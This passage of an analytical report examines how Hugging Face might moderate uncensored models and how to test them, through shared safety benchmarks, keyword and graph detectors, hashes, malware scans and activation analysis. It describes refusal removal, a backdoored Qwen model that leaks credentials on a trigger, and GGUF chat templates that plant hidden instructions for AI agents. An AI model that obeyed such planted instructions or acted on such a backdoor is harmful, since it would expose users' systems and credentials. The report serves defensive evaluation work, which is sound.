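How an uploader modified a model can also indicate its purpose. An uploader who fine-tunes a model on examples of attacks has added a specific skill, whereas one who removes refusals has made the model more willing to use the skills it already had. Moderators could consider that difference when the training data are available. GitHub, the largest platform for sharing software code, says that it examines AI projects in context when it enforces its rules on synthetic media, including how their authors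 have configured and marketed them. For security tools, GitHub explicitly allows "dual-use" content, which can serve both defence and attack, and assumes that people post it with good intentions, though it may restrict such content in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Hugging Face could similarly presume that people upload uncensored models with good intentions, and state which evidence would overturn that presumption.

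The rule on content that attempts to "generate malicious code" could reach further, because a moderator might apply it to any model that writes malware on request, whatever its maker intended. But that reading would be hard to confine to uncensored models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, as Stokel-Walker reports, so much of the relevant skill is in the base model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once Anthropic's researchers had removed its safety restrictions. If being able to write malicious code is enough for a ban, the platform would probably have to remove the base model, its derivatives and many other good coding models.

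Hugging Face could instead ban uncensored models as a class. This would be easier to enforce, because a tester can measure how often a model refuses without guessing at anyone's motives. The company would have to set a threshold for refusals, since even deliberately uncensored models sometimes refuse and some models were never trained to refuse. A ban would also remove models that defenders and filter-builders use, unless it made an exception. Neither security clause mentions refusals, so the ban would be a new rule rather than stricter enforcement of existing rules.

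Philipp Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". He has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but it is a fair objection to treating every uncensored model as a weapon. It does less to address worries about the answers such a model will give. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the collection of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries that a platform offering unrestricted access to models with the safeguards already removed also serves people who would not have gone to that trouble.

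Weidmann and Woodward can both be right, because an uncensored model may be made for no criminal purpose and still make crime easier for some of the people who download it. The disagreement is about whether the platform should judge an upload by its maker's intention or by the likely effect of distributing it. Andy Arditi, an AI researcher whose work helped establish the scientific basis for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

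Relying on developers for safeguards is also difficult because other people can remove those safeguards. In 2024, Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. The developer of Alder can train it carefully, but someone else can remove that part and publish the result. Responsibility for the new model then falls on the person who removed its safeguard. A deployer may add a filter later, but many users will run the model themselves, without a deployer to filter its answers.

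### Consistency and error rates

Hugging Face has reportedly treated apparently similar models differently at least three times, in cases involving singing politicians, sexual deepfakes and cyberattack models. The company has given few reasons, and outsiders cannot work out a rule that explains all of these decisions. Uploaders therefore face the arbitrary treatment that published rules should prevent. For people whose likeness a model reproduces, the problem is instead that a clear violation can stay online after the company has received the link.

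But we cannot work out the company's error rate from a handful of cases, because reporters looked for violations it had missed and had no reason to write about models it had removed promptly. Suppose that 3,000 of the platform's three million models broke its rules. If staff removed 95% of them, 150 would remain, and if staff removed only 10%, 2,700 would remain. A reporter who found a dozen could not tell which had happened. Wrongful removals are even harder for outsiders to count, because they can no longer examine the models.

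The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year. The first reports in a harmonised format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In its comments on the draft format, Hugging Face argued that platforms should report how many violations they miss and how much acceptable content they wrongly flag, broken down by language and demographic group, because an overall accuracy figure was not enough. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has published these figures for its own moderation, and in July 2026 Senator Hassan still had to ask the company for basic counts.

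## The case for a shared testing effort

Hosting platforms and developers could do their part more easily if they knew how hosted models behave, but for most models nobody knows. Some researchers therefore think the main thing missing is common measurement. They want organisations to run the same tests on the same models and publish the results.

Netan Mangal, a research engineer at the British company Secure Agentics, argues for a shared testing effort in a funding proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. He writes that organisations that want to deploy an open-weight model typically test its safety themselves, and that hundreds or thousands of them run much the same tests. They keep the results private, so the next organisation has to start again. Nobody can tell whether open-weight models are getting safer from one release to the next, and neither regulators nor the people who release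 models have a shared set of facts to act on.

Suppose 200 companies are considering Alder for customer service, and each uses 20 hours of computing to test it on the same set of harmful prompts. Together they use 4,000 hours to repeat one test. Their results may still differ, because one company might count a partial answer as a refusal and another might not. A single public test would take 20 hours, and the companies could use the remaining 3,980 to test for risks specific to their own products.

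Mangal does not count the duplicated tests, which would be hard to do because the tests are private. Popular models also likely have the most duplication. No company has tested the compressed copy of Alder's descendant, so there are no results to pool, and somebody would still have to decide to test it and pay for the work.

Casper and colleagues give other reasons to coordinate evaluation. They expect that measuring safety across many models would help people manage current risks and model future ones. Groups working separately on tampering use different attacks and measures of effort, so their results are hard to compare or trust. Without common tests, developers also have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in whatever evaluation they choose. If researchers tried many attacks and defences in a standard way, they could learn which tests are redundant, and later testing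 would take fewer resources.

### What developers report

Much of the public information about hosted models is in their model cards. Hugging Face provides a template with sections for evaluation and for bias, risks and limitations. In its guide, it asks developers to state what they tested, how, and with what results. This provides a shared format, but developers choose their own tests. If one card reports a model's accuracy on school science questions and another reports a model's refusals of harmful requests, a reader cannot compare the two models, even though both developers filled in the evaluation section.

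Chakraborti and colleagues measured how often developers fill in these sections. They excluded repositories with private files or histories and models that were not ready for use, then ran a scanner developed by Hugging Face staff over the remaining model cards. They discarded placeholder text that some software adds to new cards, such as "More information needed", so that it would not count as documentation. By this count, 15.9% of models had a documented evaluation and 2.2% had documented risks. Only about 0.1% had both and a figure for carbon emissions.

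Individuals contributed about 88% of the models. The researchers point out that a thorough risk assessment requires several kinds of expertise, which someone working alone may lack. A shared test would help these contributors most, since they could cite a result instead of designing an evaluation.

The researchers also examined 7,092 models with known size and training data. Developers who had documented an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks, after adjustment for factors such as popularity and team size. This may only mean that careful developers do both. But among the 789 of these models that had entered Hugging Face's performance leaderboard, each increase of one standard deviation in a model's score was associated with 53% lower odds that its developer had documented risks. Competing for a high score evidently does not lead developers to report on safety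 too, so a shared effort would have to measure safety directly.

Even the 2.2% probably overstates how much safety testing developers have reported. The scanner detects whether a section has been filled in, and a developer can fill in the risk section with a general warning without testing anything.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard is the best precedent for automated testing of thousands of open models. Its first edition ran from May 2023 to June 2024. Developers submitted language models, and every model took the same six tests. These covered school science, two kinds of common-sense reasoning, an exam in 57 subjects, common online falsehoods, and mathematical word problems. Each test used a fixed number of worked examples in the prompt, from none to 25. Hugging Face ranked the models by their combined score. Users checked for models that had seen the test questions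 in training, and suspect entries were marked on the leaderboard.

The first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard collected 7,173 complete submissions, equal to about 1% of the repositories on the platform when that edition closed. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds some 7,000 public datasets from it. In total, the leaderboard evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's evaluation team. The first edition handled about 18 submissions a day. At that rate, testing the 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads would take more than six years, though a project with more machines could go faster.

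The project's full computing bill is not public. The closest figure comes from a launch post for the second edition, quoted in *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard*, which said the company had "burned 300 H100" to run new tests on all the major open language models. The post did not say how long these Nvidia data-centre chips ran, so the total cost can't be worked out from it. If one H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 300 of them cost $14,400 a day.

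Hugging Face needed the second edition because models had begun to approach human performance on popular tests. It chose new tests that were more difficult and harder to game. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. Gaming may explain part of that movement, but the new tests also measured different skills, so honest developers' models would have moved too.

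The leaderboard's second edition lasted less than a year. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired, and listed other leaderboards that the community maintained. Upkeep may have been part of the reason, since the first set of tests had become too easy in about a year and each replacement meant rerunning the major models.

The leaderboard measured capability rather than safety. Its test of whether models repeat online falsehoods was the closest to a safety test, but a model could top the ranking and still answer every harmful request. Safety tests are also harder to automate, because a tester has to judge whether a reply to a harmful request actually helps, while a science question has a known answer. A shared safety project also couldn't rely on developers to enter their models voluntarily, as the leaderboard did, because the makers of the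 most dangerous ones would stay away. It would have to choose the models itself.

According to *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, Hugging Face and its partners introduced four leaderboards, including one for trust and safety and one for a model's tendency to generate falsehoods. These leaderboards also relied on people submitting models.

### RiskRubric

RiskRubric.ai is a public set of report cards for AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for computer security, leads it with the company Noma Security, whose software automates the tests. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* announced it to the platform's users on 18 September 2025. RiskRubric gives each model more than 1,000 prompts that test whether it behaves consistently, and more than 200 adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts include jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore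 its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants to make the model disobey its operator. RiskRubric also scans the model's code and reviews its documentation.

RiskRubric converts the results into a score from 0 to 100 on each of six "pillars", then combines these into an overall score and a letter grade from A to F. The descriptions below come mainly from *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), and the weights from *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026).

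| Pillar | What testers examine | Original weight | Weight in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosures about data and training; licence | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much answers vary on repetition | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data; leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Harmful content under adversarial prompts | 15% | 16% |
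| Reputation | The model's history | 5% | None |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system exceeds its assigned scope | None | 16% |

When the alliance announced RiskRubric in August 2025, it said the project covered more than 40 models, with monthly updates. That is about 0.1% of the 44,000 most downloaded models. The report cards are free, and the September launch press release, *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard*, calls the assessments "vendor-neutral". Overall scores in September 2025 ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and scores for the safety pillar varied most between models.

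Catteddu, the alliance's chief technology officer, acknowledges that relying on one testing engine gave RiskRubric a single viewpoint and limited its growth. In version 2, which the alliance planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, several organisations run their own engines under a common method. They must keep the raw test records for audit, state which version of the method they used, and get stable scores when they repeat a test. A confidence index shows how many engines contributed to a score. Using several engines should expose errors specific to one of them, but it is less likely to expose a flaw in the common method, because every engine would share it.

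### Newer and smaller efforts

Mangal proposes an Open Source Model Safety Index, which would rank models and publish a "safety card" for each. It would score each model's resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, its harmful capability, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and its safety when it acts as an agent. A sixth dimension, the interpretability of the model's internal workings, is still exploratory. Unlike RiskRubric, the index would also include a pilot study of how much safety some models lose after fine-tuning.

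Mangal had tested one model when he asked for $13,400 to test 10 to 15 more over three to four months. Most of the money would pay for computing, and he would work unpaid alongside a full-time job. BlueDot Impact had given him $2,000 in July 2026, but nobody had made an offer on the Manifund page. At his budget of roughly $900 to $1,300 a model, testing the 44,000 most downloaded models would cost between about $40 million and $60 million, though the total could be lower because much of the work of building the system would not need repeating. That is far more than one engineer could manage, but much less than Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

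Nvidia is already involved in shared testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in AI models. Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, helped develop it, and Hugging Face is among the contributors. The tools use a list of 30 risks that Nvidia and Microsoft drew up, grouped into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses the same list in its public Safety Index. Common definitions let testers combine results without all using the same software.

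On the same day, Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan, 2026). The tracker publishes results for leading open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. Others can reuse the data if they credit the source.

Most of these projects are designed for companies choosing a model, and they mainly test models that companies might choose. A bank can look up a well-known chat model before buying a service built on it, but a moderator at Hugging Face would find nothing on whether an obscure image editor will undress people in photos. Gaining more customers will not by itself extend testing to models that no respectable customer wants, though supporters of shared testing can reply that a common method has to start somewhere.

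A shared result also helps only users who can tell that it applies to their file. Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to check a model's origin before testing its behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A cryptographic signature from the publisher can confirm that a file is unchanged, so a user could safely apply a published result for Alder to an exact copy and detect an altered one. Without a signature, users could mistakenly apply the original's good grade to a tampered model. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model that made it hand over a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger, which a standard set of prompts would be unlikely to include.

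### Training to the test

Once a test is public, its questions can get into training data, deliberately or by accident. Mangal names this as the main risk to his index, because scores would rise without the models becoming safer. Some training on a safety test may be harmless or even useful, since a model that has learned to refuse 500 harmful requests at least refuses those. But the score is misleading if the model still answers similar requests that are worded differently.

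Mangal's remedy is to keep part of the test private and publish the difference between a model's scores on the public and private parts. If Alder refused 96% of the public requests but only 70% of comparable private ones, readers would know to distrust the first figure. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, already works partly in this way, with about half of its prompts public. Private prompts make a test harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair and have to trust whoever holds them.

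### One grade for different harms

A single grade can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested 20 commercial models in ten areas and found overall scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores differed much more between areas, averaging 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A platform worried about deepfakes would therefore learn little from an overall score.

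RiskRubric's overall score can mislead because it is a weighted average. Under the original weights, a model that scored zero for safety and 95 on every other pillar would get 81 overall, which is the median. It would also clear the threshold of 75 that Hugging Face suggested as an example for companies choosing models. Such a model is unlikely, because one with no resistance to harmful requests would probably also fail the jailbreak tests in the security pillar. RiskRubric also publishes the score for each pillar, and users can filter by these scores. But the safety score combines many harms, and a moderator would need the result for a particular one.

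Refusals create a similar problem, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Scale AI pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports a separate score for unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis also tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests.

### The sponsors' interests

Many of the organisations that pay for shared tests also have something to sell. Tumeryk (2026) announced that its chief executive had co-written the concept paper for RiskRubric's second version, and in the same release promoted its own assessment service based on it. A company in that position gains if the method favours what its product measures, even if it scores every model honestly. RiskRubric requires testers to disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's products, but this rule doesn't address a company's influence over the method.

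Nvidia has a larger stake because it publishes open models and is buying the platform that distributes them. It is also helping to define the risks that others will test those models for. In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft were among more than 20 companies that signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack*. These companies may sincerely believe that good tests make restrictions unnecessary, but a regulator would still have reason to want tests from someone with no interest in the results.

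Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI laboratories, but says it funds its public ones itself and keeps full control over the findings. One early result supports that claim, because it reflects badly on Gray Swan's partner Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the prompt-injection benchmark was not one of the 12 that Gray Swan and Nvidia developed together, so the result is no evidence about those.

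### Publishing the weakest models

People can use a ranking to avoid unsafe models, but misusers can also use it to choose which to download. When Hugging Face announced RiskRubric, it predicted that attackers would focus on the weakest performers. A public list would add little for openly uncensored models, since thousands already carry searchable tags. It would reveal more about a model like Alder-Vet, whose makers do not know that it has lost some of its refusals. Testers could tell the college and the platform first, and publish only after the college has had time to replace the files.

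Results on harmful capability are probably more sensitive than compliance rates. Someone who can remove a model's refusals gains little from learning that another model has none, but could gain much more from learning which model would be most useful for making a weapon. A shared project could therefore publish compliance rates and give detailed capability results only to platforms and public institutes. The public would then have to trust part of the comparison without seeing the results behind it. Gray Swan has chosen to be more open and includes benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities in its public tracker.

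## Whether inexpensive checks can find unsafe models

Testing hosted models would take far less work if a cheaper check could identify which ones to test. Most of the available methods examine a model's description, files or weights without running it. Activation analysis, the most expensive method, runs the model but only records its internal activations while it reads a request, so testers don't have to generate or judge answers.

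### Names and descriptions

The cheapest check is a search for words such as "uncensored" in names, tags and model cards. It uses text the platform already stores, so it works equally well on models of any size. The roughly 6,500 models that Stokel-Walker reported for July 2026 openly carried such tags.

A search can only detect what an uploader chose to write, and it also returns models that mention the search terms for other reasons. The research firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific makers of uncensored models. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 5,367, or about 30%, as false positives. The search could not find a model uploaded under a generic name with an empty card.

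Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to infer more from the same kind of text. They ruled out testing every model because installing one takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, installing the 700,000 models on the platform in June 2024 would take a single machine about 13 years. So they looked at how models are related. One derivative's card had no information about whether the model had safeguards, but it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material, so they inferred that the model was probably uncensored. When they tested it, it answered about 93% of harmful requests.

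They built a program that makes such inferences automatically. It starts by drawing a graph in which every model and every dataset is a point. An arrow runs from each point to whatever somebody made from it by training, merging, compressing or copying. The program also turns each card's text and stated origins into a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network then recalculates each point's list from those of its neighbours:

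h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a neighbour u, W is a matrix that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is the weight it gives to that neighbour. The network uses the result to estimate how likely the model is to be uncensored. A compressed copy with little description of its own can therefore get a higher estimate because of the model it came from.

Lin and colleagues trained the network on 1,218 models labelled as uncensored and 1,218 labelled as having safeguards, plus 171 labelled datasets. It correctly classified 98.85% of the labelled models held back from training. Keyword matching got 74% right, and a large language model that read each description got 85%. A simpler method that passed labels along the arrows without reading any text got 87%, so both the text and the relations seem to contribute. They then applied the network to 17,104 models and identified 11,598 as uncensored.

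The labels also came from descriptions, which makes the accuracy figure less impressive. The uncensored examples came from a directory website and from models tagged as uncensored. For the other examples, two reviewers picked company and non-profit models whose descriptions claimed safety training. The program may therefore have partly learned to distinguish company model cards from hobbyist ones.

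A behavioural check gives more independent support. Lin and colleagues drew 48 flagged models at random, added the models they came from, and sent 55 harmful requests to each of the resulting 106 models. Those classed as uncensored answered 69% of the requests and refused the rest, while those classed as having safeguards answered 23%. Because the sample started from flagged models, the check gives little indication of how many uncensored models the program had missed.

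More than nine in ten of the program's 17,104 candidates came from searches for words such as "uncensored", so it sorted models that were already likely to qualify and never searched the whole platform. Lin and colleagues also define "uncensored" broadly, to include models that never had safeguards. Their most downloaded example, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without any moderation. The figure of 11,598 therefore includes more than just models whose refusals somebody removed.

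Some of the mistakes would create bad incentives if a platform acted on them. The program classed Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored because its description warns about risks in its output, even though Meta had given the model safety training. Uploaders who saw this would learn to leave such warnings out, and few uploaders document risks already. Hugging Face's own "Not For All Audiences" label is a poor substitute, since only 1,916 of the 11,598 models had it.

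### File fingerprints

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single character in a file produces a completely different one. A platform can compare the hash of each new upload with the hashes of known harmful files, without opening the file or trusting its name.

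KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) shows how little work it can take to identify a copy of a known unsafe model. Hugging Face had disabled a model that carried hidden instructions for AI agents, and the German site checked whether a model on another platform, Ollama, was the same file. It requested Ollama's list of the model's components, which includes their hashes, and found an exact match without downloading the model. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads. The uploader had also published three identical copies on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so one hash on a shared list would presumably have been enough to find all four.

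A hash match shows only that two files are the same, so somebody must already have judged one of them. Matching also fails after any change to the file, even a harmless one. The last uploader in the Alder example offers the compressed model in several sizes, and each size has its own hash. This is a serious limitation for uncensored models, because about two-thirds of those that 10a Labs counted were compressed repackagings, which a list of the originals' hashes would not find.

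Like a publisher's signature, a hash can also clear a file that exactly matches a tested version.

### Malware scans

Malware scanning is the only check that already runs on nearly all hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file whenever the owner saves a change or somebody visits the repository's page. If the scanner flags a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning, and the company advises the owner to remove it.

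Outside firms also scan models. Protect AI looks for risky formats such as Pickle, among other threats. By 1 April 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. It had reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, but this includes anything suspicious, so it is not a count of attacks. Since October 2025, file pages have also shown results from the malware-checking service VirusTotal (VirusTotal, 2025). Cisco inspects models as they enter Hugging Face and passes the results to its security products.

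Scanners mostly find what their makers programmed them to find. One scanner on Hugging Face uses a list of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs reports that researchers found other functions that could run code but weren't on the list. The scanner also failed to read some damaged files properly.

Harmful code can be in a repository's other files, where a check of the weights alone would miss it. In May 2026 somebody uploaded an imitation of an OpenAI release with a script for fetching malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that it was among the platform's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its model card was a nearly exact copy of OpenAI's, so a search of descriptions would not have found it either.

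The security researcher Düzgün ran the widest independent scan so far on 26 November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

All five models used GGUF, the usual format for running compressed language models on personal computers. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that formats a conversation as input for the model. The templates in these models added instructions that users could not see. In three models, the instructions were for AI agents with permission to run commands on a computer. The other two files also contained a hidden Windows program that would give an attacker remote control, and the template made the model output a request for the user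 to run a command that would start the program. ThreatRoundup notes that loading a model did nothing by itself.

Düzgün's scanner can check for both tricks without running a model. It examines the template for suspicious instructions and looks for data in a part of the file that ordinary software ignores. The scanner read 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the platform had 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes of weights. That is an average of about 11 gigabytes each, so running every model would have been far more work.

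Antivirus programs and the scanners for older model formats had not flagged these files. The templates of the two models with the hidden program were harmless when the account uploaded them. The account changed them within days, so a scan at upload would have missed the change. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, but this counts only models that used tricks the scan could recognise. The figure also doesn't measure harmful output, and the repositories that passed included thousands of openly uncensored models. Düzgün's tool can rebuild an infected file without the malware while leaving the weights unchanged, so an uncensored model cleaned this way will still answer harmful requests.

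### Weights

The remaining checks examine the model itself. A tester who has both a derivative and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other to measure how much has changed, and where. This requires no prompts, but the tester must know the derivative's lineage to choose the right base model. Compression also complicates the comparison, because rounding slightly alters most of the weights.

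It is also hard to tell what a change does from its size. Given Arditi's finding about refusals, a small edit in the right place might remove them altogether. The veterinary college could change many more of Alder's weights and leave its refusals mostly intact.

A more ambitious approach would train a program to predict a model's behaviour directly from its weights. The program would need to learn from many models that have already been tested, and these are scarce. Even if it worked for one architecture, it might not work for another, where weights in the same position have different functions.

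### Activations

In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026), who works at Google Cloud, looks for traces of safety training in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. He starts from the observation that models with safety training tend to represent harmful and harmless requests differently.

His scanner uses 16 pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair have similar wording, but only one asks for something harmful. The scanner feeds each request to the model and records the activations at the end of it, in layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. For any one layer, the record of a request is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The scanner finds the average point for the harmful requests and the average point for the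 harmless ones, and draws a line through the two. It then measures where each request falls along that line and calculates:

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests, and σ is the typical spread within the two groups. Averages of 9 and 1 with a spread of 2 give a separation of 4, so the groups hardly overlap. The scanner keeps the result from the layer with the greatest separation. It repeats the process for attempts to override a model's instructions and for requests that a model should refuse.

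A model passes if its lowest separation is above 3.5. The scanner treats a model below 2.0 as having no safety training and gives a warning for anything in between. An optional step compares the model with a clean copy of its base. The line should point in nearly the same direction in both, with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical, and the separation should have changed by less than 20%.

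Messenger tried this on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with between one and nine billion weights. Seven were developers' chat versions, two had not yet had any chat or safety training, and five were uncensored models. He also gave each model 20 harmful requests and measured how often it complied. The table shows half of the results, the half that uses the separation for harmful requests.

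| Model | Separation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed by editing the weights | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored by further training | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training | 0.69 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusals removed | 4.54 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, chat version | 1.39 | 95% |

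Across all 14 models, those with greater separation tended to have lower compliance (correlation −0.546). Separation accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in compliance. When Messenger compared only the models' rankings, the correlation weakened to −0.42, which could easily be chance in so small a sample.

He tested the thresholds by setting them from 13 models and classifying the fourteenth, repeating this for every model. The scanner classified ten of the 14 correctly, or 71%. Two of its four errors reflect problems with the labels more than with the scanner. The scanner rated the Mistral chat version as critical, and that model was labelled safe even though it complied with nearly every request. The scanner also rated the edited Llama model as critical, when its label corresponded only to a warning.

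The other two errors are more serious. The Gemma model without refusals had almost the same separation as the original, but it complied with every request, while the original complied with 5%. The further-trained Llama model also passed, although it complied with 97% of requests. Messenger looked for a layer that would expose either model and found none.

He reports that comparing the Gemma model with its clean base catches it, but his figures make that less certain. The average similarity of direction was about 0.83 and the separation had changed by around 15%, both within the limits he had set. The similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers, so the result depends on which layers the tester examines. The comparison did not catch the further-trained Llama model.

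These failures may have occurred because separation measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model can do that and still answer both. Even Llama's official chat version complied with 57% of the requests despite a separation of 5.67. Messenger suggests that models like the further-trained one may have changed mainly in their last layers, which determine the output words, and that detecting them may require checking those layers or testing the models' behaviour.

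The measurements are also imprecise. When he resampled the 16 pairs to see how much the results depended on them, the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 units wide. The gap between the "critical" and "pass" thresholds is only 1.5 units, so a different set of pairs could put many models in a different category.

Activation analysis has an advantage over hashes because it can still work after a model is compressed. In an earlier test, compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight changed its separation by only 4.4%. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre chip, so three million scans would take between one and four machine-years, plus the time to fetch the files. But the behavioural test of 20 harmful requests took only two to three minutes per model, so skipping it saves very little time once a tester has downloaded and loaded the model. Messenger recommends using the scanner to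 decide which models to examine first, then running behavioural tests even on models that pass.

### Rare models and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate check will produce many false alarms if the models it looks for are rare. Suppose that Hugging Face hosts 3,000,000 models, of which 12,182 are uncensored. The uncensored count comes from 10a Labs' keyword search and is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true figure. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of uncensored models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). The table compares this detector with one whose specificity is 99.9%.

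| | 95% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored models flagged | 11,573 | 11,573 |
| Uncensored models missed | 609 | 609 |
| Other models flagged | 149,391 | 2,988 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 79% |

There are about 245 other models for every uncensored one, so even a small error rate among the others can produce more false flags than there are uncensored models. The test by Lin and colleagues hides this problem because half of its labelled models were uncensored. If their program made mistakes at the same rate as in the test across all three million models, it would wrongly flag about 34,000, and only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

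A specificity of 99.9% is also hard to demonstrate. A tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 harmless models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand. Lin and colleagues had only 1,218 models labelled as having safeguards, and Messenger had seven chat versions, one of which complied with almost everything.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the platform does with flagged models. If Hugging Face removed every model that the 95% detector flagged, more than nine in ten removals would be mistakes. If it instead gave each flagged model a one-hour behavioural test, it would need about 18 machine-years of computing, compared with 342 for testing all three million. A detector far too inaccurate to justify removals could therefore still save most of the computing time needed to test every model.

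The 609 missed models would remain untested, and the number could be much higher in practice. Researchers measure sensitivity mainly on models that openly call themselves uncensored, and uploaders can drop that description once a platform acts on it. Evading an activation scan takes more skill, but Messenger acknowledges that people could test their own models with his scanner. Two of the five uncensored models in his sample passed its basic check, with no sign that their makers had tried to evade it.

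Checks that find every uncensored model would still miss other unsafe ones. An image editor that undresses people on request may have an innocent description and clean files, and if its developer never trained it to refuse, a check for removed safety training would find nothing. Running the model on a test image may be the quickest way to find out what it does.

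## Whether behavioural tests can cover so many different models

To test an unknown model, a tester downloads it, identifies its architecture, loads it in software that supports that architecture, sends it prompts in the correct format, and scores the answers. A short script can do all of this for a popular chat model, but it fails on many other uploads, and the step at which it fails varies.

### From the download to an answer

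Downloading a model is slow but simple. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) profiled thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes. A repository of that size takes about two minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, roughly as long as a short test.

Although a configuration file usually states the architecture, Sokhansanj needed two programs to run just 25 language models, one for files in the GGUF format and another for the rest, and he left out a format made for Apple computers. Some repositories contain several compressed versions of a model. He counted each repository as one model because he found no feasible way to separate the versions. A platform that wanted a result for every version would have to run more tests than it has repositories.

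Standard software cannot load a new architecture until somebody adds support for it, so some uploaders supply their own loading code. This code may be malicious, so testers need to run it on an isolated machine. A script that skips it is safer but leaves those models untested.

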